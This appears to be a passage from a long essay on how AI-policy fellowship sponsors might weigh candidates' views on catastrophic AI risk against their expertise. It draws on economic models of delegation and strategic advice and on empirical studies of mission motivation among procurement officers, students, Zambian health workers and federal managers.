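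The official is either a slacker, who cares only about pay, or a zealot, who also cares about policy, and the legislature cannot tell which. A zealot's preferred outcome, p, differs from the legislature's, which is zero. After the first period, either type can leave for an outside job that pays more than the government does.

In the model, slackers don't care how policy turns out, and they never become experts. Expertise is useful only in the government job and doesn't raise their pay, so they gain nothing from acquiring it. They leave for better pay after the first period.

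A zealot can gain from expertise, because an expert can offset the shock and move the outcome towards p. But expertise is worthless if D is zero, because the official cannot use it to change the policy. Gailmard and Patty also assume that c is greater than the benefit of expertise in a single period. A zealot therefore acquires expertise only if the job is reasonably secure and will later bring enough discretion, which is in effect a reward that only zealots value.

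The legislature will not give discretion to someone it knows to be untrained, because an untrained zealot would just push policy towards p. It gives limited discretion to a newcomer, who may or may not have trained. A proven expert gets at least as much discretion as a newcomer, and usually more.

An example with invented numbers shows why a legislature would accept this bargain. The shock is −9, 0 or 9 with equal probability. With no expert, the policy stays at 0 and the outcome misses the legislature's target by 6 on average. Now suppose an expert zealot who wants an outcome of 3 sets the policy, with a limit of 9. The zealot gets that outcome by setting the policy at −6 when the shock is 9 and at 3 when there is no shock. When the shock is −9, the zealot would need a policy of 12 but can go only to 9, so the outcome is 0. The average miss falls from 6 to 2. An expert with no agenda would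 have reduced it to zero, but someone with no agenda had no reason to become an expert.

The model has only two kinds of stable result. In one, which Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", nobody trains or stays, and the legislature grants no discretion. In the other, "politicized competence", every zealot trains and tries to stay, and every slacker leaves. The legislature therefore "can have either politicized competence or none at all", unless the zealots want exactly what it wants. The designers of the American civil service had hoped instead for neutral experts who would carry out whatever elected politicians decided.

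This is a good reason to be wary of Ben, the economics graduate with no settled opinion about AI, but a weaker reason to prefer Tom to Helen. A zealot in the model is anyone who cares how policy turns out, and Helen, who has traced smuggled chips through four countries, probably qualifies. The theory supports choosing people with convictions about their field, whether or not those convictions include a fear of catastrophe.

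The result also applies only to expertise that is worth less outside the job, such as knowledge of an agency's procedures and records. People learn machine learning or contract law whatever their views on policy, because many employers will pay for those skills. Cameron and colleagues find that agencies need quite different personnel policies depending on whether their employees' expertise is valuable in the private sector, as much AI expertise is.

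Fellowships are also much shorter than the careers in the model, and Gailmard and Patty find that officials do not acquire expertise when they have almost no prospect of staying. A fellow who expects to leave in June has little reason to master a committee's procedures, however much they fear AI, though one who hopes to turn the placement into a permanent job has more.

The model implies that a sponsor that sends many worried people into the same agency could make each of them less likely to stay. As zealots become more common, one who leaves can be more confident that a successor will care just as much and do the work. When nearly every candidate is a zealot, none of them finds it worthwhile to become an expert.

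### The host's ally or the sponsor's

The ally principle and Gailmard and Patty's model both concern a superior who chooses or empowers its own agent. A fellowship has both a sponsor and a host, and only the host can give the fellow work. By this theory, the fellow should therefore be someone whose aims are close to the host's.

Suppose the scale in the example measures how strict AI testing rules should be, and the host wants 0 while the sponsor wants 24. If the sponsor sent an expert who also wants 24, a host that knew this would grant no discretion, because the expert would use any freedom to pull the rules further from what the host wants. The outcomes would be −9, 0 and 9, as if nobody had come, and their average distance from the sponsor's goal would be 24. If the sponsor instead sent the expert who wants 3, the host would allow the limit of 9, and the outcomes would be 3, 3 and 0.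 Their average distance from the sponsor's goal would be 22, so even the sponsor does better with the more moderate expert.

Jo's model supports the same conclusion for a junior fellow whose boss can overrule any decision. If the boss wants 0 and will tolerate 1, a fellow who wants 3 and a fellow who wants 24 both get 1.

These calculations assume that the host knows what the fellow wants, but a senator's chief of staff may not. They also depend on how much the host's views differ from the sponsor's. If the senator is already very worried about loss of control over AI, Ruth is an ally of both, and the sponsor gives up nothing by sending her.

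## What is the case for recruiting experts whatever their views on the risk?

A congressional office that accepts a fellow wants someone who can read bills, prepare hearings and cover meetings. People who put expertise first argue that a fellow who drafts well may end up writing part of the law, but that one the office cannot trust with a draft will have little effect on AI policy, however strongly he or she feels about catastrophe.

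### What it takes to write a workable AI law

ethanelasky (2026), in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, listed seven AI bills and drafts then in circulation in Congress, from a bill on reporting AI incidents to a ban on superintelligence. Most are modest. Few voters follow them and the parties have not lined up for or against, so the final wording is still open. Members of Congress often leave such details to their staff, who sometimes write a bill or an amendment themselves.

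Some of the bills would create independent verification organisations, which are outside evaluators licensed by the government to test AI systems. People involved in the drafting told ethanelasky that these evaluators might have to be for-profit companies. They might also be barred from hiring anyone who had recently left a leading AI company, even someone who owned no shares in it, and from taking money from funders with ties to those companies. ethanelasky heard this in conversation and had no text to share, so the conditions may never appear in a bill.

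The second and third conditions could disqualify METR and Apollo Research, two groups with long experience of testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour. The ban on tied money might exclude any evaluator with a grant from Coefficient Giving, which Dustin Moskovitz funds, because he was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. ethanelasky feared that such a law would let an AI company escape blame for passing over the best evaluator. Tom, the philosophy graduate who fears catastrophe, might recommend the two conditions because they sound like protection against industry influence.

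An experienced drafter would ask what each condition is for. If the aim is independence, requiring evaluators to be businesses may work against it, because a business that tests AI models is likely to get its income from the companies that make them. Ruth, the procurement lawyer, would know ways to manage a conflict of interest without banning an organisation, such as making it disclose its funders or keeping its staff from testing a former employer's models. She would also count how many organisations could still qualify. If only two did, companies would wait months for a test and Congress would come under pressure to waive the test.

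An agency also has to issue the licence. Agencies can do only what a statute empowers them to do, so the statute has to specify who may refuse or withdraw a licence, on what grounds, and how an evaluator can appeal. Congress must then appropriate money for the staff to do this work. A newcomer like Tom could easily help pass a law that no agency has the money to carry out.

The bill then needs votes, and a member who insists on the funding ban may mainly want an assurance that no company can buy a favourable result. That member might accept a disclosure rule instead, and someone who has negotiated bills before will know to ask. A Horizon fellow would be in an awkward position advising the office on the ban, because much of Horizon's money comes from the Moskovitz fortune.

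Yet skill in drafting would not have helped Ruth see that the conditions excluded METR. ethanelasky noticed because people who work in AI safety know who the evaluators are, who pays them and where their staff used to work. This knowledge is also domain expertise, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to have it.

The argument for policy experts still holds, because knowledge about evaluators is easy to pass on. ethanelasky advises people in AI safety to take a congressional office a memo of half a page to three pages, and thinks this would take them several hours. A three-page memo can't teach an office to draft a statute. But the memo has to reach someone who thinks it matters, and Helen, the sceptical export-control specialist, might give it low priority.

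### Does the movement underrate experience?

People inside effective altruism have complained that its organisations undervalue experience relative to intelligence and "value alignment", meaning agreement with the movement's aims. One insider who agreed had wanted Effective Ventures, the legal home of several of the movement's best-known projects, to hire more outside experts. They listed every major problem they knew the charity had faced and noted whether outside experts had helped, hoping to make the case. To their disappointment, outsiders had done better than the movement's own people in some cases and worse in about as many. A second person tried a similar exercise and also found stark examples on both sides.

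Neither of them described the cases in the discussion, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Another participant suspected that the charity had mostly called in outsiders after insiders had already created the problem. On this view, the experts were like a new player joining a team that had trained for years in a different style, and their record is weak evidence of what would have happened if the charity had hired them at the start. The person who made the original complaint accepted that agreement and general intelligence matter most in some jobs, but still wanted experience to count for more because they thought many of the movement's organisations had gone too far in discounting it.

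At Effective Ventures, the outside expert had to learn an unfamiliar institution. In a Senate office, Tom would be the newcomer, while someone who had worked in Congress for ten years would already know how things were done. If unfamiliarity held the charity's experts back, their mixed record is a reason for caution about sending enthusiasts to Washington.

### Recruiting outside the founding community

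*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, argues that the AI safety field has drawn on too narrow a group of people. For years its members preferred private meetings with researchers, executives and officials to public campaigning, and industry lobbyists and populist politicians have since filled the gap. A protest in San Francisco that March attracted a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and mostly men, although polls show that many Americans dislike AI. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, the biggest complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity.

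Alex McCoy, who is building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will inevitably address AI, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. A sponsor that accepted this would want recruits who can bring those groups in, such as a union lawyer who knows which members of Congress worry about automation.

But a recruit can come from outside the founding community and still share its main fear about AI. John Sherman worked in television and video for decades, knew nothing about AI until a few years ago, and now calls extinction his primary concern. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, made him its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning AI labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant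 that the public would reasonably want the companies shut down. His case supports looking for talent in new places, but it has little bearing on whether to recruit sceptics, because he would pass any test of shared risk views.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects a mass movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the vague public support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular campaign could damage both. He also fears that a coalition that tries to answer everyone's worries will end up dropping existential risk, which came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll. A class of fellows could also end up neglecting that risk if each specialist works on what he or she considers most important and none chooses loss of control.

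### Experts who oppose the sponsor's aims

A skilled recruit could also use that skill against the sponsor's aims. If Helen can repair the conditions for licensing evaluators, she can also leave them as they are and let the law fail. She could recommend a two-year study first, or suggest giving enforcement to an agency with no spare staff. She would not have to lie, and each suggestion might sound prudent to a senator who had never dealt with the subject. Samin made this kind of complaint about some Horizon fellows.

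How much harm this does depends partly on who would advise the senator otherwise. AI companies employ plenty of lobbyists who can argue that a testing rule is unworkable, so Helen may add little to the opposition. She would do more damage in an office that trusted her because she was not a lobbyist. She might also be right that the rule is bad. Many sceptical experts don't want to block anything. A sponsor could turn away a candidate who hopes to defeat testing laws without requiring everyone else to believe in catastrophic risk, a requirement that would shrink the pool of applicants.

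The same worry applies to Tom if he is more loyal to his sponsor than to the senator. Economists have worked out how much an adviser can usefully tell someone with different aims.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

Suppose a senator is deciding how strict a testing rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best answer for the senator depends on facts that only the fellow knows, and before hearing any advice the senator considers every answer equally likely. The fellow is loyal to a sponsor, who wants the rule to be stricter than the senator's best answer by a fixed amount, b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the rule and what that side wants. The fellow can say anything without penalty, and the senator knows b but cannot check the facts.

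Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission*. If the senator believed every report, the fellow would add b to the right number. The senator would learn to subtract b, and the fellow would then add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the answer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.

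The bias determines how many ranges there can be. The senator's best response to a message is to choose the middle of the range it refers to. If the answer lies exactly on the border between a lower range of length x and an upper range of length y, the fellow must be indifferent between the two messages, because otherwise he would use the wrong one for answers close to the border. His ideal rule, the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the middles of the two ranges. That halfway point is the border plus (y − x)/4, so y − x = 4b, and each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

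If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1 because the ranges fill the scale. Since L must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the fellow can convey at most three.

| Bias, b | Most messages possible | Ranges the senator can tell apart | Senator's average loss | Loss if the fellow chose the rule |
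|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

If the fellow's bias is 0.25 or more, the fellow can convey nothing, and the senator does no better than with no adviser. The threshold depends on the model. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that if messages sometimes get garbled, an adviser with a bias of nearly 0.5 can still convey something.

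Even with a bias of 0.2, the senator learns little from most of the fellow's advice. Nine times out of ten the fellow recommends a strict rule, and the senator sets it at 0.55 whether the right answer is 0.15 or 0.95. The senator learns much more when a fellow known to want strict rules recommends a light one, because the right answer must then be below 0.1.

The sponsor suffers from this too. Its average loss is the senator's plus b squared, or about 0.10 when b is 0.2. If the fellow could commit to telling the senator the exact truth, the sponsor's loss would fall to 0.04. A sponsor should therefore want its fellows to serve the host honestly, even when it would prefer a different policy.

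In every row, the senator would lose less by letting the fellow choose the rule than by listening to guarded advice, because a constant bias does less harm than vagueness. This holds until b passes about 0.29. A senator cannot hand over a vote, but an office that copies a fellow's recommendation into a bill does something similar, which helps explain why the fellow's own aims matter so much to sponsors and hosts.

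The direction of the bias doesn't affect the result. If Helen wanted a weaker testing rule so that the money could go to export enforcement, she would be as hard to learn from as a fellow who wanted the rule strengthened by the same amount. Knowledge can outweigh agreement here too. An expert with a bias of 0.1 reduces the senator's loss to 0.031, from the 0.083 it would be with an unbiased adviser who doesn't know the answer.

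### Advisers who see the facts differently

An office can often check what a fellow says by reading the statute, calling the agency or asking for the study behind a claim. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) examine an adviser who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and who has to work to find it. In their main model, the adviser and the decision maker want the same outcome but start with different opinions about the facts, and each knows the other's opinion.

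Suppose the senator thinks the right level of testing is 0 and the fellow thinks it is 2, on a scale that also allows negative numbers. Both would give new evidence the same weight as their existing opinion. Without evidence, the senator chooses 0, which the fellow believes is wrong by 2. With evidence, their opinions move to within 1 of each other. The fellow's loss from disagreement is the square of the gap, as before, so it falls from 4 to 1. A fellow who already agreed with the senator would have no such gain, so the one who disagrees will work harder to find evidence. Che and Kartik call this the persuasion motive.

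If the evidence points to 4, the senator would move to 2 and the fellow to 3, so the fellow discloses it. If it points to −2, the senator would move to −1 and the fellow to 0. The senator will choose 0 without the evidence, so the fellow withholds it. If it points to −6, the senator would move to −3 and the fellow to −2. The fellow discloses it because −3 is closer to −2 than 0 is. So the fellow hides mildly unwelcome evidence but reveals evidence strong enough to change his own mind.

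A senator who knows the fellow's opinion will be suspicious when the fellow reports finding no evidence, and will move a little further from the fellow's view. The fellow can avoid this only by producing evidence, which gives him a second reason to look for it.

If fellows found evidence equally often whatever their opinions, the senator should choose one who agreed. Che and Kartik prove that when finding evidence depends on effort, the senator does better with a fellow who disagrees at least slightly. A fellow who disagrees very slightly hides almost nothing, and the extra effort outweighs the loss. As the disagreement grows, the fellow works harder but withholds more.

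This holds for differences of opinion about facts. An adviser who agrees with the senator about the facts but wants stricter rules has no reason to expect evidence to change the senator's mind, so the persuasion motive disappears. Che and Kartik find that a slight difference in preferences does not necessarily help the senator, and in a numerical example it does harm.

Disputes about catastrophic AI risk involve differences over both facts and values. If Ruth thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the senator thinks it is 0.1%, they disagree about a fact, and Ruth has good reason to look for test results that might change the senator's mind. But if a fellow wants more testing because he cares far more than the senator does about people who will live thousands of years from now, test results won't settle their disagreement.

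Some of the model's assumptions fit a legislative office fairly well: the senator keeps the final decision, and the office cannot pay a fellow by results. Staff can verify much of what a fellow tells them, although a forecast of what AI will do in five years is closer to the unverifiable talk that Crawford and Sobel studied. The assumption that each side knows the other's opinion is less likely to hold, because a fellow may not mention his views on extinction and the office may not ask. An office also has many advisers, and a lobbyist will supply contrary evidence that the fellow left out. Whether an audience believes an adviser with a known commitment is partly an empirical question, and experiments on credibility address it.

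Che and Kartik find that disagreement motivates an adviser when the decision maker keeps authority. Handing the decision to the adviser removes that motive, because the adviser no longer has to persuade anyone. Gailmard and Patty find nearly the opposite, because officials in their model acquire expertise only if they will have discretion to use it. The two models describe different jobs. Che and Kartik's adviser resembles a fellow in a Senate office, who can only recommend. Gailmard and Patty's official is closer to someone in an agency who writes the rules.

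Che and Kartik assume that candidates are equally good at finding evidence, so their model is no help in choosing between Tom and Helen. It does suggest sending people to work for officials who disagree with them somewhat. A senator who thinks catastrophe is far-fetched would get the most diligent work from someone like Ruth, while one who already gives speeches about extinction would learn more from Helen.

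### Can a sponsor persuade experts later?

A sponsor would have less reason to select recruits for their beliefs if it could recruit experts and convince them afterwards. Alexandra Souly changed careers after one course, but she is only one example. American judges provide a much larger test.

In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running an economics course for federal judges that lasted about two weeks. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, economists with very different politics, though one regular instructor recalled that the liberals got the less contentious topics. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who was among them, wrote that the teaching was very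 intense.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how the course affected judges' decisions. Judges who attended already differed from those who didn't, so the study looked at how a judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. This comparison was fairer partly because courts largely assign cases to judges at random. The year a judge attended was also partly a matter of luck, because for about a decade the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied.

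After the course, appeals judges used about 0.3 standard deviations more economics language in their opinions. They also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law, which many law-and-economics scholars had criticised. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The effect was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs, and smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect the weaker effect for drug crimes to lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. If they are right, the judges had picked up specific arguments as well as a general outlook.

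The course's effect looks smaller on a broader measure of conservative voting. Before attending, judges voted conservatively in 46% of economics cases. On the most cautious estimate, the course raised this by 5 percentage points, which means it changed about 9% of the votes that weren't already conservative (5 ÷ 54). Another estimate was 30 points, but it came from a small sample of cases. The course had no clear effect on conservative voting in cases unrelated to economics.

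The study has several weaknesses. In some versions of the analysis, judges' votes on the agencies had already begun to shift before they attended, so a few may have signed up because their views were changing. The method can detect only short-run effects, and the change in language faded with time. Organisers also sent judges further material and invited them to more events, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of this other contact. Ash and colleagues reported in an early working paper that attendees favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but they described the antitrust results as mixed in the later version. The study also cannot show how judges who never attended would have responded.

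That last gap matters most for a sponsor that hopes to convince Helen. All the judges in the main comparison had chosen to attend, and a sceptic may decline two weeks of lectures on extinction, even in a pleasant location. Ash and colleagues also think economics persuaded judges because it is rigorous and was taught by scholars with reputations to protect, and that judges would have seen through obviously slanted material. A course on AI risk might have the same effect if it used published test results and included serious critics. Horizon could not use such a course to change its fellows' views and still claim to teach no policy positions.

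A judge whose views change can apply them in the next case, whereas a fellow whose views change still has to convince the host. Sponsors are also not the only ones who can change a fellow's mind. Corporations helped to pay for Manne's seminars, and AI companies can afford to fund similar ones. If two weeks can change how a federal judge votes, a sponsor cannot assume that Tom's fear of catastrophe will survive several years of meetings with people who want to talk him out of it.

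## Do public servants who believe in the mission perform better?

Tom's fear of catastrophe might make him more hard-working as well as more loyal. Mission motivation is a willingness to work harder, or for less pay, because you believe in the organisation's purpose. If its effect on performance is large, it could make up for some of what Tom doesn't know about appropriations bills. Economists have tried to measure this effect among procurement officers, students and rural health workers. Political scientists have compared federal programmes run by a president's supporters with programmes run by career officials.

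### The same official under a different president

People who believe in an organisation's purpose may also be more able or experienced than colleagues who don't, so simply comparing the two groups can be misleading. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) avoided this problem by following the same US officials under different presidents. A procurement officer who is a registered Democrat usually keeps her job when a Republican enters the White House. Her skills haven't changed, but she now works for an administration whose aims she probably dislikes.

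Spenkuch and colleagues linked federal personnel records to voter registrations, and then to contracts for services and building works from 2004 to 2019. The data cover about 1.08 million contracts, 15,187 officers and two changes of party in the White House, from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump. For each contract, they calculated the cost overrun, which is the percentage change from the initial cost to the final cost.

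On average, contracts cost 18.6% more than planned. When an officer's own party held the White House, overruns were about 1.1 percentage points lower, or 6% of the average overrun. On a $1 million contract, that would save about $11,000 of an average overrun of $186,000. The estimate hardly changed when the comparison was limited to officers in the same department and year, and it was about the same for both changes of president.

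Most of the saving came from contracts worth at least $25,000, where alignment cut overruns by 1.8 points. On smaller contracts the difference could easily have been due to chance. One would expect this if motivation is the cause, because big contracts depend more on the officer's effort. Alignment also reduced delays on contracts planned to last 148 days or more, which would save three or four days on a 200-day contract.

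Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign, in the number, size or difficulty of contracts, that departments gave easier work to officers who supported the president. A drop in morale is a more likely explanation. In a staff survey with 5.6 million responses, groups with more Democrats found their work more important and were more willing to put in extra effort when a Democrat was president. The survey did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each respondent's sex, minority status and department. Staff whose party matched the president's also reported more useful feedback from their supervisors, which may explain some of the gain.

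The study's main weakness is that it uses party registration to measure belief in the mission. A Democrat who buys cleaning services for the Department of Agriculture may have no opinion about farm policy under either party. The data also omit the Defense Department, which accounts for about a third of such contracts.

### Believers, opponents and people who don't mind

The procurement results cannot show whether officers work better than usual under a president they support or worse under one they oppose. A sponsor needs to know which is true. Helen is sceptical about catastrophe but isn't trying to cause one, so she may be closer to neutral about the mission than hostile to it.

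An experiment during the 2012 presidential election separated the two effects. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in the working paper *Motivating Agents*, surveyed students at their college about politics. About two weeks later, they began bringing the students, 207 in all, into a laboratory. To test ability, they first had each student spend 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters to the college's donors. They then randomly assigned each student to prepare letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. Everyone received $20, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

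Students working for the candidate they preferred completed an average of 15.6 letters, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by those working for his opponent. Most of the gap came from students who completed none. About a third of those assigned to the candidate they opposed completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 assigned to the candidate they preferred. Among students who completed at least one letter, the gap was only about two letters.

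Paying students by the letter raised output most among those working for the opposing side, from 6.3 letters to 11.8. Among those working for their own side, output rose from 14.7 to 16.6. The published version of *Motivating Agents* (2016) likewise concludes that performance pay works mainly on workers who are mismatched with the mission.

The earlier survey let each student split $100 between themselves and a candidate's campaign. Carpenter and Gong treated students who gave nothing as neutral, meaning that they didn't much mind who won.

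| Student's attitude to the assigned candidate | Average letters completed |
|---|---|
| Supports him | 15.8 |
| Neutral | 12.8 |
| Supports his opponent | 7.3 |

Students produced three more letters than neutral students when they supported their assigned candidate, and five and a half fewer when they opposed the candidate. The researchers also measured how far each student stood from the assigned candidate on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. Students one step away worked about as hard as those who stood exactly where the candidate did, while those four steps away produced about seven fewer letters. If fellows behave in the same way, a sponsor would avoid most of the loss by turning away people who oppose its aims, and would gain less by also requiring support for them. The comparison with neutral students is less reliable than the rest because researchers can't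 assign neutrality at random. The neutral students, who kept the whole $100, may have differed from the others in more than their politics.

The 72% gap is probably far larger than any a sponsor would see. The task took 15 minutes, and students who refused to do it still received $20. Those who stuffed no letters for Romney were probably making a political choice, but a fellow would soon have to explain why they had written no memos.

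Other experiments have found smaller benefits from matching people to causes, or none. In *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, workers whose cause matched their preferences worked no harder than workers assigned one at random, even when the participants came from a specially motivated pool. A socially useful mission did let employers spend less on pay. These results are compatible with Carpenter and Gong's if people work about equally hard for most good causes but resist helping an opponent.

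### Does ambition drive out motivation?

Zwetsloot worried that paying Horizon's fellows too much would attract the wrong applicants. Zambia's health ministry had a similar worry in 2010, when it created a civil service job that involved visiting rural households, giving basic care and referring patients to clinics. Charities had usually filled such roles with volunteers. The ministry's head of human resources wondered whether recruits who saw themselves as civil servants would still "be connected to the community".

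Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, tested this by randomly assigning 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters. One poster stressed the chance to rise to better jobs such as nurse or clinical officer, and the other stressed service to family and neighbours. All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned that they had the same career prospects. Since the job was identical, any later difference in their work should reflect who had applied.

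To check that the training had worked as intended, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that described the job's benefits. On arrival, recruits who had seen the career poster put 38% more weight on career prospects than the others, but this difference had disappeared after the training.

Interviewers met 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career poster had higher average exam scores (24.8 against 23.3), and more of them hoped to reach a higher rank. Their average social motivation was a little lower (2.34 against 2.51), though this difference could be due to chance. The social motivation measure combined whether applicants expected to stay in the community with how far they saw its interests as their own.

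This gap in motivation appeared only among the weaker applicants. Among those with the best exam results, the two groups cared about the community equally. Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that people with good exam results can usually earn a living in other ways, so those who apply for a modest post in a remote village probably care about the work.

Local panels gave a lot of weight to ability, so they mostly chose from the top applicants. The people they selected in the career districts had better exam results than those in the community districts (27.2 against 25.6) and the same social motivation (2.55). If the panels had chosen at random, the career recruits would typically have been slightly less socially motivated than the community recruits.

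Over their first 18 months, the 307 new workers reported each household visit by text message. Recruits from the community poster averaged 319 visits, and recruits from the career poster averaged 94 more (29%). The career recruits' visits were just as long, and they held nearly twice as many community meetings. In the districts with the career poster, the number of women giving birth in health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts. In the community-poster districts, 21% of young children were underweight. The share was about 5 percentage points lower in the career-poster districts, though the evidence for this difference is statistically borderline.

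The traits the researchers measured, including exam results, account for only 44% of the gap in visits. Both groups reported working similar hours. The career recruits may have been better at planning, which matters when houses are far apart and the roads are bad.

The measure of social motivation relies on what applicants said about themselves on the day of a job interview. The local labour market was also unusual, since only 4.4% of people in these areas had the schooling to apply, and more than half of those had done no paid work in the past year. Results from other places differ. Deserranno (2019), cited by Ashraf and colleagues, found that the prospect of higher earnings discouraged socially motivated people from applying to a charity whose staff combined health promotion with sales.

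A fellowship can advertise good careers without losing committed people, provided that it then selects strictly for ability. Horizon's emphasis on career transitions may therefore harm motivation less than its critics fear, although none of this shows that the people it attracts care about catastrophic risk in particular.

### When loyalty comes with less experience

Presidents often face a choice like the one between Tom and Helen when they decide who will run a federal programme. A political appointee is likely to share the president's aims, while a career manager may not, but has usually spent longer in the agency.

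Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared politically appointed bureau chiefs with chiefs drawn from the civil service, using the numerical grades that the George W. Bush administration gave federal programmes under its Program Assessment Rating Tool. The appointees got systematically lower management grades. The career chiefs also had more direct experience of their bureaus and stayed longer. According to Good Authority, a political science website, career managers also tend to know the subject and to have management skills suited to the public sector.

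In a later study, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), Gallo and Lewis examined 1,016 programmes and separated managers who had come from the president's campaign or party from those appointed for other reasons. Programmes run by campaign and party people got lower grades than programmes run by other appointees or by career executives. Gallo and Lewis thought that such appointments gave presidents political capital and arguably improved accountability, but somewhat reduced performance.

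These managers were not assigned at random, so this is the weakest of the evidence on cause and effect. A president might send loyalists to programmes that are already in trouble, or keep the most demanding ones for professionals. In a 2011 web appendix to his 2007 study, Lewis also considered whether some appointees want their programmes to fail. An administration that thinks a programme wastes money may appoint someone to shrink it, and a low grade would then reflect loyalty rather than incompetence.

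### Where the results agree and where they differ

| Who | Comparison | Sample | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US procurement officers | The same officer with and without their party in the White House | 1.08 million contracts, 15,187 officers | Overruns 1.1 points lower when aligned, against an average of 18.6% | Party stands in for belief in the mission; no defence contracts |
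| US students in the 2012 election | Random assignment to the preferred candidate or his opponent | 207 students | 15.6 letters for the preferred candidate, 9.1 for the opponent | A 15-minute task with little at stake |
| Zambian health workers | Career poster or community poster, assigned at random by district | 48 districts, 307 workers | 29% more household visits by career recruits, with equal social motivation | Self-reported motivation; few other jobs nearby |
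| Managers of US federal programmes | Campaign and party appointees against other appointees and career executives | 1,016 programmes | Lower grades for campaign and party appointees | No random assignment; some appointees may want a programme to fail |

The procurement officers and the students both did worse when they worked for a cause or leader they opposed. How much worse they did depends heavily on the job. Experienced officials with contracts to manage performed nearly as well as before, while students with no reason to cooperate often did nothing.

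A president's campaign staff share his purpose but apparently don't make excellent managers. Experience helps reconcile this with the procurement study, which compares each officer with herself, so her knowledge of contracting is nearly constant and only her sympathy with the administration changes. A campaign worker who takes over a federal programme brings more sympathy and, often, less knowledge. The lower grades suggest that the missing knowledge hurts performance more than the sympathy helps, though Lewis's evidence is not strong enough to prove it.

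In Zambia, the panels avoided the trade-off by finding recruits who were both able and motivated. A sponsor that can attract more people like Ruth should do so. These studies are a reason to choose Ruth over an equally skilled lawyer who opposes AI safety rules. They are a much weaker reason to choose Tom over Helen, because the likely gain in effort is modest and the gap in expertise is wide.

### How much applies to AI policy

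None of these studies measured beliefs about AI. If those beliefs work in the same way, their effect would depend on whether recruits agree with the people they work for, as it did for the procurement officers. The officers' performance changed because the president changed, while their own opinions stayed the same. *What drives motivated agents* reports a similar result from an experiment, in which workers mostly cared whether the person they worked for shared their mission.

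A fellow works for the host. If Tom joins a senator who finds talk of catastrophe embarrassing, he may be in the position of a Democratic procurement officer under Trump, however much he agrees with his sponsor. Helen might be happier there and do better work. Che and Kartik's model implies the opposite, because an adviser who disagrees with the boss about the facts has a reason to look for evidence. Both could be right, because a fellow can hope to change a senator's mind, while a procurement officer cannot change the president's by managing a contract well. Tom's motivation might last as long as he thinks he is making progress in persuading the senator.

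Fellows also have incentives that procurement officers lack. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that large overruns harmed an officer's chances of promotion, but a fellow on a one-year placement needs a good reference and a next job. Those needs may keep a sceptic working hard on a bill about loss of control, just as payment per letter kept some Democrats working for Romney.

The reasoning behind the Zambian result may apply even more strongly to AI. A machine-learning researcher who could earn several times as much at an AI company gives up a lot to take a fellowship. But a year in Congress could also increase what she can earn later, and a company might hire her for her contacts. Her sacrifice would then be temporary, so it would reveal less about her motives than a move to a remote health post would.

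Party loyalty also differs from a belief about a hazard because it combines values, identity and opinions on dozens of subjects, and it seldom changes. Among the federal employees whom Spenkuch and colleagues matched to voter records from 2014 to 2020, only 6% switched party between versions of the records. A belief that AI could escape human control is narrower, and new evidence can overturn it. People in both parties hold it, so a worried Republican placed with a worried Democrat would agree with the host about AI but disagree about most of the office's other work. The procurement study suggests that this disagreement could affect the Republican's effort, but it doesn't show how much the shared worry would offset that effect.

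The measure of success is the hardest part of these findings to apply to policy advice. Both parties want contracts to finish on budget, a campaign wants more letters, and a village benefits when a health worker visits more families, so extra effort nearly always helps. But Tom could give up his weekends to get the ban on industry-linked funding into the AI testing bill, and the ban might make the law worse.

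## Does selecting on risk views bring in better judgement or only agreement?

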